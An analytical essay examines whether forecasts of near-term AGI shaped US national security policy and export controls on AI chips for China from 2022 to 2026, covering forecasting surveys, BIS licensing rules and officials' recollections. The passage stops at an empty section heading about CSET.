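# Forecasts of near-term AGI in national security strategy and chip export controls

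## The forecasts and the policy tools

Forecasts of near-term artificial general intelligence (AGI) are predictions that, within a few years, AI will do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. In the United States and some allied countries, officials, company heads and analysts have used such forecasts to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips, for government-led AGI projects and for treating AI as a race. Opponents argue that AGI is much further off, or that sound policy should not depend on a date at all. Understanding this debate requires knowing how forecasters estimate a date and how US export rules keep chips from reaching China.

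### Terms

Definitions of AGI vary, so a forecast date means little without the definition it uses. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a small research group, defines it as AI that is "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or something comparable will arrive, and a short timeline puts that date within about five years.

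The shortest timelines rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to build better AI, which can then build a better system in turn. In its full form no human takes part, but partial versions already exist. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses a six-level scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It cites an estimate by Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, that over 90 per cent of the company's work is at or above the level "AI collaborates", two steps short of full autonomy. According to the same paper, OpenAI's research staff were using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour in November 2026. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. The AI researchers who gave their views in *AI Researchers'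 Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected AI to speed people up, then to handle sub-tasks under human direction, and eventually to run whole research cycles alone. All but two were willing to discuss an "intelligence explosion" as the natural consequence, though they differed widely on when it would come and how fast.

Self-improvement of this kind would make the date of AGI strategically important, because a lead of a few months could widen until its holder has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all rivals. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper by Barath Harithas, who then worked there, says strategic planners believe that the first country to reach AGI "will usher in the hundred-year dynasty".

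### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, asks about two milestones. It defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, "unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labor as the point when "machines could be built" to carry out any occupation better and at lower cost than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.hu, reports the answers researchers gave in December 2024, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. They gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of full automation of labor by 2098.

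The 56-year gap cannot be explained by one milestone being harder than the other. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations (2098) should be no later than the date for tasks (2042). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), discussing the previous round of the survey, where the dates were 2047 and 2116, explains that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey question is about what machines "could be built" to do, which does not depend on deployment. Portfolio.hu reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the difference is so large. The gap makes the survey awkward to use in policy, because officials can accurately cite it for whichever date they want, one within a working career or one near the end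 of the century.

### Where the forecasts stood in November 2026

The newest forecast is the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which revised the project's dates on 10 November. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a standing panel's answers from April and May. Superforecasters are generalists with strong records of prediction. The figure below for Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, is from early 2026 and comes second-hand from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

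| Forecast | What has to exist | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
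| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI on the market that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists (80% likely) | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
| Metaculus (TechBullion) | "AGI", with no definition given | None given | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
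| AI Impacts survey (Portfolio.hu) | AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted (the condition in the previous round) | 50% by 2042 |

The 2027 forecast relies heavily on one estimate from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Three months earlier, even using their most aggressive model, they had estimated a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

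They then forecast the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. A straight line through recent growth in research taste, roughly the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, reaches it by the end of 2027. An exponential curve through self-reported gains in labour productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model has a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate. The agreement is probably weaker evidence than it looks, since most of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on numbers from inside Anthropic.

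The group's forecasts have also shifted considerably in both directions within a short time. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By April, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, its scenario from the year before. In November, it judged the AI-driven acceleration to be five months ahead of the scenario. Forecasters should be willing to revise their views, but such revisions are awkward for a government choosing controls that take years to show results.

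The group decided in August that its dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with nobody holding it back. If a government slowed development and no superhuman researcher appeared in 2027, that would not refute the group's estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 needs the opposite adjustment, because it applies only if the panel comes to agree this century that AGI exists. Multiplying by the probability of that agreement gives about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, the experts' conditional 25th percentile, and about 40 per cent by 2050. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions. The definition is also demanding, since it covers "every occupation" and sets a cost ceiling. There is also some sign that the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. All three groups surveyed gave medians of between three and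 four hours for the longest software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. But eighteen months of faster progress than expected is not enough to tell how far away AGI is. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of forecasts from five kinds of expert, found none of them especially reliable.

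The two remaining rows of the table deserve less weight as evidence of forecasts in late 2026. The AI Impacts answers were more than eighteen months old at publication. They came from 1,580 respondents, a response rate of 10 per cent, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. TechBullion's article predates the events that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts, and it misreports the result of the 2023 AI Impacts survey as 2040 instead of 2047.

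Other predictions don't define AGI at all. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of forecasts with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could score it a year later. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes Anthropic's forecast scorable by listing abilities it implies, such as automating the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. It counts the forecast as clearly false if AI obviously has none of these abilities by the start of July 2027. Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. In an October 2026 poll by the website Cybernews, reported in Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 per cent of 103 researchers said that AGI exists, while 52.4 per cent said that reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough.

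### Why governments control compute

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, the processing power that trains and runs models. Compute is the easiest of these to stop at a border, because it comes as heavy, expensive hardware from a handful of manufacturers, while algorithms can be emailed. Compute also matters more the more one trusts scaling laws, which Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes as the idea that model performance rises at predictable rates with model size, data and computing power. If they hold, Segal writes, superintelligence could come within three to five years, though he adds that it is "not a given". CSIS estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors and expects a single leading model in 2030 to need millions. On this view, restricting China's access to chips slows its AI development, and the compute gap, the ratio of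 compute available to US firms to compute available to Chinese firms, shows who is ahead. For the end of 2025, CSIS projected 14.3 million AI chips for US firms and 4.6 million for Chinese firms, or about three to one. Segal's figures for May 2025, which measure the performance of chip clusters instead of counting chips, give the United States 75 per cent of the world total and China 15 per cent, or five to one. Neither ratio is enough to predict who will lead, since China needs only enough chips in one place for one good laboratory, as CSIS points out, and more efficient algorithms could make chips matter less.

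### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. It amended them on 7 October 2022 to cover advanced computing chips, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. Exporters of controlled chips must apply for a licence, and BIS decides each application under a review policy. It normally refuses applications under a presumption of denial, but weighs each one individually under case-by-case review. The choice of policy can matter as much as the list of controlled goods. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence but now had a real prospect of getting one. The conditions in the Federal Register include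 a cap on shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to US customers.

Whether a chip needs a licence depends largely on a performance threshold. BIS measures performance as total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Any such threshold gives manufacturers an incentive to design chips that fall just below it. CSIS projected that China would have 2.69 million chips at the end of 2025, more than half of them models that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market.

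The Entity List targets buyers, naming organisations that exporters may not supply with controlled items without a licence. The choice of names is often contested. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, has been under scrutiny for possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist it and that the Commerce Department had not, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. A listed firm can also try to buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS wrote a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended it until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

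Controls on finished chips limit what Chinese companies can train this year, and separate controls on chipmaking machines limit what the country's factories can produce later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, to the controls. It also extended American jurisdiction to some goods made abroad with US technology, because foreign suppliers could otherwise fill China's orders.

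For a long time these controls did not cover remote access, because a Chinese company that rents processing time on chips in Malaysia imports nothing. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. On 16 November 2026 BIS responded by tying chip licences to the customers of the data centre that will house the chips. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any of 22 listed countries, including China. Twelve million TPP is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips,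 at some 16,000 TPP each.

### Four relations between a forecast and a policy

People who say that chip controls are "based on" short timelines can mean four different things:

1. The forecast is stated as a reason. Lifland and colleagues write that if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, it is urgent to pause or slow frontier development.
2. The forecast is presupposed without being stated. CSIS treats export controls as a way to get the United States to AGI ahead of China, which assumes that AGI is within reach, yet it gives no arrival date and calls the timeline uncertain.
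3. The forecast is a cause of the decision. Suppose an adviser who expects AGI in five years persuades a president to restrict chips, and the published rule mentions only weapons.
4. The forecast is needed for the policy to be justified. A crash programme that starves other research in order to reach AGI by 2030 is a mistake if AGI is thirty years away.

A reader can find a stated reason in the text and can often reconstruct a presupposition from the argument. Establishing a cause is harder because it requires testimony or records of what motivated the decision-makers. BIS said that its November 2026 rule would stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions, and the rule appeared days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy with links to Megaspeed. The published purpose would be the same whether or not someone in the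 Treasury or the National Security Council, which wrote the rule, also expected AGI by 2028.

Whether a control is justified is a separate question, and archival records cannot settle it. An official may adopt a control because of a forecast that turns out to be badly wrong, but the control may still be worth having because it denies chips to weapons designers.

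## The reasons written into US chip export rules, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, US officials have mostly justified chip controls by pointing to weapons, military planning, surveillance and cyberattacks. When explaining what each control was for, they did not predict when AGI or a comparable capability would arrive. A few of the documents contain dates, but these refer to other things, such as a Chinese government target or the years a quota covers.

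| Date | Speech, rule or decision | Stated purpose or harm | Timeline in the stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Jake Sullivan's speech on technology policy | The largest possible lead in chips; military modernisation and economic growth | Key technologies will matter most "over the coming decade" |
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips for China | Weapons of mass destruction, military decision-making, human rights abuses | None for a capability; China's goal of leading in AI by 2030 |
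| October 2023 | Update to the 2022 controls | Chips "critical for military advantage" | None |
| December 2024 | Controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory | Advanced weapons and military uses of AI | None |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Advanced AI in the hands of malicious actors | None for a capability; chip quotas for 2025 to 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | Use of the chip in a Chinese supercomputer | None |
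| July 2025 | Reversal on the H20 | Keeping Chinese developers on American technology | None |
| January 2026 | Rule on licences for Nvidia's H200 chip | US leadership in AI; supply for US customers | None |
| November 2026 | Rule on remote access | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, disinformation | None |

BIS explains each rule in a preamble, which can be long. The November 2026 rule runs to 132 pages, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A forecast could appear elsewhere in such a document, so the table shows only the purposes officials put forward.

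### The largest possible lead, 2022 to 2024

Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave his speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first controls. Until then the United States had followed a "sliding scale" approach, trying to stay a couple of chip generations ahead of its rivals while letting them buy older technology. Sullivan said it must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Under the sliding scale, the best chip China could buy improved whenever American chips did. Seeking the largest possible lead means keeping that limit fixed while American chips get faster, so the gap widens with each generation.

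Sullivan gave reasons for wanting this lead but no date by which it would bring benefits. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he predicted that a few technologies would be especially important "over the coming decade". He grouped AI with microelectronics and quantum information systems, and credited advances in computing with scientific discoveries, economic growth and the modernisation of armed forces. The speech is consistent with expecting AGI by 2027 or expecting only better missiles.

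BIS published the first controls on 7 October, covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. In its announcement, BIS said China used such technology to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to make its military decision-making faster and more accurate, and to commit human rights abuses. Thea Kendler, then an assistant secretary of commerce, added that China used its computing capabilities to surveil its own citizens. She also mentioned that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, a target its government had set in 2017. BIS described these harms as already happening, so they would justify the controls just as well if AGI never arrived.

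Under the original thresholds, a chip needed a licence only if it both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, and Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the data exchange. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the data-exchange part of the test. It also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, which became important in the later dispute over remote access. In a later notice, BIS described the purpose of the 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". The preamble to the 2023 rules repeats the concern about military decision-making and adds electronic warfare, signals intelligence and facial-recognition surveillance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* cites press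 reports that BIS would update the rules at least once a year.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to the chips that China makes for itself. BIS said its new rules were meant to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), a law-firm summary, connects those chips with advanced weapon systems and with AI that has military applications. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, lists "delaying China's development of advanced AI" as one of the aims.

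A forecast of AGI could matter more to the aim of delay than to the claims of 2022, because a delay is more useful if something important happens before it ends. But a general can want a rival's weapons programme delayed by two years without knowing when AGI will arrive.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its abandonment

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's last major set of chip controls, on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. Exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the country's tier. Close allies could have bought chips almost freely, while countries under US arms embargoes could have expected a refusal. Most other countries would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's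 *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) quotes the grounds on which BIS would have reviewed exports: "the sensitivity of the destination", the amount of computing power or performance of the model, and the security requirements that the recipient had accepted.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS wanted the rule to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors and to let buyers who accepted security conditions have the best American models and the chip clusters needed to train them. In its own announcement, the White House said the dangers were the development of weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, and human rights abuses such as mass surveillance.

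BIS also planned to control AI models themselves. Exporters would have needed a licence for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The control was aimed at frontier models, the most capable of their time, and covered those that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Such a limit is based on the assumption that models become more dangerous as developers use more computing power to train them. It works the same way whether the first truly dangerous model is one year away or fifteen. BIS did have to look ahead to 2027 for the quotas, but only to decide how much computing power to allow each country.

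In the same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the checks that contract chipmakers must make on their customers. Manufacturers now had to presume that certain advanced logic chips were controlled data-centre chips unless they could show otherwise. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) states that its aims are to protect national security and to help manufacturers comply.

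Exporters were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, according to JD Supra. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and US allies had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about whom to trust with American chips, but neither based its stated case on when AGI would arrive.

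The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) quotes a 2025 regulatory agenda in which BIS planned to rescind "portions" of the rule and write a more streamlined replacement. The delay left companies unsure of what still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS had to confirm that the 2023 licence requirement still covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

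In July BIS loosened the controls for the United Arab Emirates, letting its government and approved companies get advanced chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) cited decades of strategic cooperation and a 2025 agreement on AI. It also said the change would not compromise the building of digital infrastructure in the United States.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

BIS can restrict a single product by writing to its manufacturer, without publishing a rule. In April 2025 it used this power to restrict the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall below the 2023 thresholds. Nvidia told investors that the government was worried about the chip ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the company announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump said that Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the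 sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Neither his argument nor the worry about supercomputers depends on when AGI arrives.

The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, with about 15,800 TPP compared with 2,400. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China in return for a 25 per cent payment to the US government. He said the conditions would protect national security and that the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. On 15 January 2026 BIS followed with a rule allowing case-by-case review of chips with less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

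The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the change necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, but did not explain how selling better chips to China would strengthen that leadership. The reasons for the conditions on these sales are clearer. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or use factory capacity that those customers need. Capping the volume at half of US shipments serves a similar purpose. BIS also wanted to keep the buyer's country from overtaking the United States in advanced computing capability or supply.

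This aim is much weaker than Sullivan's. A government that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to refuse any sale that helps its rival, while one that only wants to stay ahead can allow many such sales. The official reasons include no date for either aim, and the preamble to the January rule contains no forecast of when any AI capability will arrive.

Case-by-case review was available only for direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Applications to supply a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, for example, still faced a presumption of denial. BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year.

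Trump imposed the 25 per cent charge separately from the conditions in the preamble, as a tariff on the chips when they enter the United States on their way to China. The rule supports this arrangement by requiring an independent American laboratory to test each shipment in the United States before export.

### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes harms that come from what AI models can do. The bureau writes that a company with enough rented computing power can train and run models "capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities". Its examples include "developing more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons", cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation".

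In 2022, BIS mainly described what China's armed forces and security services were doing with fast computers. By 2026, it was describing what people could do with an advanced model. This brings the official reasons closer to the debate about AGI, because the size of the danger now depends on how capable the models are. But BIS writes that computing power "can be used" for such models, and its explanation of the control does not say when they will arrive.

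The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives a narrower reason for the rule. Cloud computing had made it easier to use American chips remotely, and BIS wanted the controls on remote access to match those on physical shipments. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026), on the news site Nextgov/FCW, describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive.

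The threshold of 12 million TPP suggests what BIS was trying to stop. CSIS estimated that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 graphics processors. If these were Nvidia A100s, as outside analysts generally believe, that cluster had about ten times as much computing power as the new limit allows. A Chinese laboratory renting just under 12 million TPP would therefore need about ten times as long to repeat GPT-4's 2022 training run. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the limit is also stricter than the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, which let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

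BIS set the limit well below what a developer would need to compete at the frontier. It could have set a much higher limit if its only aim were to stop China from training AGI. The lower limit makes sense if BIS thinks smaller models are dangerous too, or if it expects customers to split their orders among several data centres. BIS already adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads, but a customer could still rent from unconnected ones.

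BIS also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show users. It says that these "do not pose the same national security threat". Systems that generate new content do not qualify, according to WilmerHale, so the rule still covers a company that wants to train a chatbot. Under the earlier performance thresholds, the same chip needed a licence whatever the buyer planned to compute on it. Here BIS distinguishes between kinds of AI and is more worried about the more general-purpose kind.

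The control can also apply to chips already abroad. If a data centre starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies after installing its chips, the owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing this when the rule came out had 90 days to get one.

BIS restricts chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for a different reason, a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up with prohibited users. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any of the five, whatever their intended use. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. When reviewing applications, BIS will consider how good the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026). Holland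 & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also restores a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities.

BIS used the same rule to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal removed the country tiers and the control on model weights, as National Law Review explains. BIS now relies on controlling the chips. Dropping the control on weights is a little surprising in a rule about the dangers of advanced models, since anyone who obtains the weights of a finished model can run it without training one.

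Lawyers have questioned whether BIS has the authority to impose the new control. BIS calls it "a logical extension of existing controls" and says that some remote access has needed a licence since 2023. But according to National Law Review, the 2023 rule did not expressly cover rented computing power. WilmerHale says BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not apply to the service of providing computing power. BIS had also supported a bill to extend them to remote access, which Congress has not passed. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about earlier data-centre deals "significant but contestable". A legal challenge would probably depend on the wording of the statute and the older rules, and a forecast of AGI would help neither side much.

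### What "super intelligence" means in the rule

The first footnote of the November 2026 rule explains that BIS uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" because Executive Order 14434 requires it. The rule's references to "advanced SI models" and "advanced Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" are therefore not forecasts of superintelligence in the usual sense, or claims that it already exists.

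Trump signed that order on 29 September 2026. Its purpose was "to replace the term" artificial intelligence, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Trump was already promoting the new name a week earlier, when Croxton (2026) described it in *'Super Intelligence'* as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which prints the order in full, links the change to AI's unpopularity and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails.

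The order defines the new terms as US law already defines "artificial intelligence". That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. Super intelligence under the order therefore includes the software that recommends films on a website, and the recommender systems that BIS exempts. The phrase "advanced SI models" also fits this reading better, since "advanced" would add very little if SI already meant AI far beyond human ability.

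The order contains one claim about progress. In its first section, Trump says that AI's improving capabilities "increasingly represent" a new era of super intelligence. He offers this as a reason for the new name, without giving a date or a test that a system would have to pass. Agencies do not have to change documents from before the order, so the January 2026 rule still uses "AI", while the November rule uses "SI". The different wording is not evidence that BIS raised its expectations of the technology between January and November.

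The meaning could still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities in the order's first section. Only Congress can change the statutory definition, and the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes. If Congress adopted a definition with a minimum level of capability, BIS would have to decide which systems reach it. A later rule on "advanced SI models" could then contain a claim about how capable AI has become.

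## Whether expectations of AGI caused the controls

Expectations about AI probably helped cause the 2022 controls. But the officials involved say they believed AI would improve as developers used more computing power, and they deny relying on a predicted date for AGI. A scandal over chip diversion explains the timing of the November 2026 remote-access rule fairly well, and there is very little evidence that worry about recursive self-improvement contributed to it.

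### What officials remember about 2022

Chris McGuire worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, including almost three years at the National Security Council (NSC). In the podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), he says that in 2021 and 2022 the staff had a theory that scaling laws would hold, so AI would improve exponentially and chips would matter far more. He recalls expecting models that could think as well as people, at least at specialised tasks. Such models could run military logistics, make better battlefield decisions than commanders and give their owners an advantage in cyberattacks.

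This comes close to expecting AGI, but McGuire says he and his colleagues differed in how sure they were that scaling laws would hold. Some had no doubt, while he thought it "a strong possibility". They could still agree on the controls because they expected the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks either way. He also says they never tied the policy to AGI or an intelligence explosion and simply wanted the largest possible lead over China.

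Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire, had heard a very different argument from the head of a major AI laboratory, who told him that the controls only had to slow China for three or four years because the race would then be over. This argument does depend on a forecast of when the race will end. But by Mallaby's account, the conversation took place two or three years before the interview, after the first controls. It helps explain why people in the industry supported the policy, but it is little evidence of why the government adopted it.

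Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the NSC, says in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* (recorded in September 2025) that the development of language models was "a big focus" when the controls began. But he says the easiest argument for people to understand was that the same chips went into computers for modelling nuclear weapons, which was true, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect. Jordan Schneider, the interviewer, guessed that such work used at most 2 per cent of the chips. If Chhabra is right, the emphasis on weapons in official statements is a poor guide to what his colleagues cared about most.

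Schneider also asked how much a small chance of far stranger futures had influenced policy. Chhabra replied by describing what AI could already do in coding and cyberattacks. His testimony is therefore evidence that language models helped motivate the controls, but it does not establish whether expectations of AGI did too.

Sullivan, who was national security adviser throughout Biden's term, remembers the order of events differently. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, recorded in mid-2025, he says the "original impetus" for the controls was to deny a serious competitor something it could turn into a military or intelligence advantage. Large language models then changed how he and his colleagues thought about which technologies to restrict. He treated AGI within a couple of years as a possibility to plan for but did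 not count on it even by 2030. He also says he finds ideas such as recursive self-improvement hard to grasp.

Sullivan seems to date the influence of language models later than McGuire and Chhabra do, but all three could be right. AI was a fairly small part of Sullivan's job for most of his term, and he says he is not a technical expert. His staff could have designed the controls around scaling laws and then persuaded him with the simpler argument that advanced chips help a rival's armed forces. Sullivan was closer to the final decision, but his staff probably knew more about why the rule covered particular chips.

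All three men spoke after AGI had become a common topic, and they had reasons to remember selectively. By 2025 an official could gain credit for having seen the AI boom coming. Chhabra had also joined Anthropic, which campaigns for export controls. McGuire has an incentive to play down AGI, since some critics say the controls only make sense if AGI is near. Statements from 2022 are free of hindsight, but they reveal less. In his speech that September, Sullivan treated AI as one important technology among several.

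### Why the United States might have acted anyway

The first controls were introduced a month before ChatGPT was released, so public excitement about chatbots cannot have caused them. Belief in scaling laws could have, because, as Mallaby points out, people inside the leading laboratories already believed in them.

Other motives for the controls were older. During Trump's first term, the United States acted against ZTE and Huawei, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. McGuire explains that officials wanted to stop Huawei from spreading its 5G base stations around the world. In 2020 they cut the company off from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, by claiming jurisdiction over chips made with American technology. Biden's staff applied the same legal device to all of China rather than one company, and to certain kinds of chips rather than all those made with American technology.

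The Huawei case shows that Washington already had a way to restrict chips, and was willing to use it, before anyone in the Biden White House had a theory about AI. It does not explain why the 2022 controls singled out the chips used in AI data centres. Belief in scaling laws explains that choice well, although concern about military supercomputers could account for some of it.

Distrust of China was also a cause. Chhabra compares seeking the largest possible lead with CoCom, the system through which Western allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. He says CoCom's members did not aim to keep the Soviets just two generations behind. That idea became popular after the Cold War, when the United States had no comparable enemy, and he thinks China's preparations for war were a reason to abandon it.

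McGuire says that he and his colleagues considered working with China to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. They decided against it because they thought they could secure a lasting lead and did not expect China to cooperate in good faith. An official who expected equally fast progress but trusted China more might have chosen cooperation, so expecting powerful AI was not enough on its own to produce the controls.

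The expectation of AGI may not have been necessary for the controls either. If McGuire is right that the policy looked worthwhile whether or not scaling laws held, some officials would have supported controls even if they doubted that AI would improve much. They might have accepted narrower ones.

### The network around CSET

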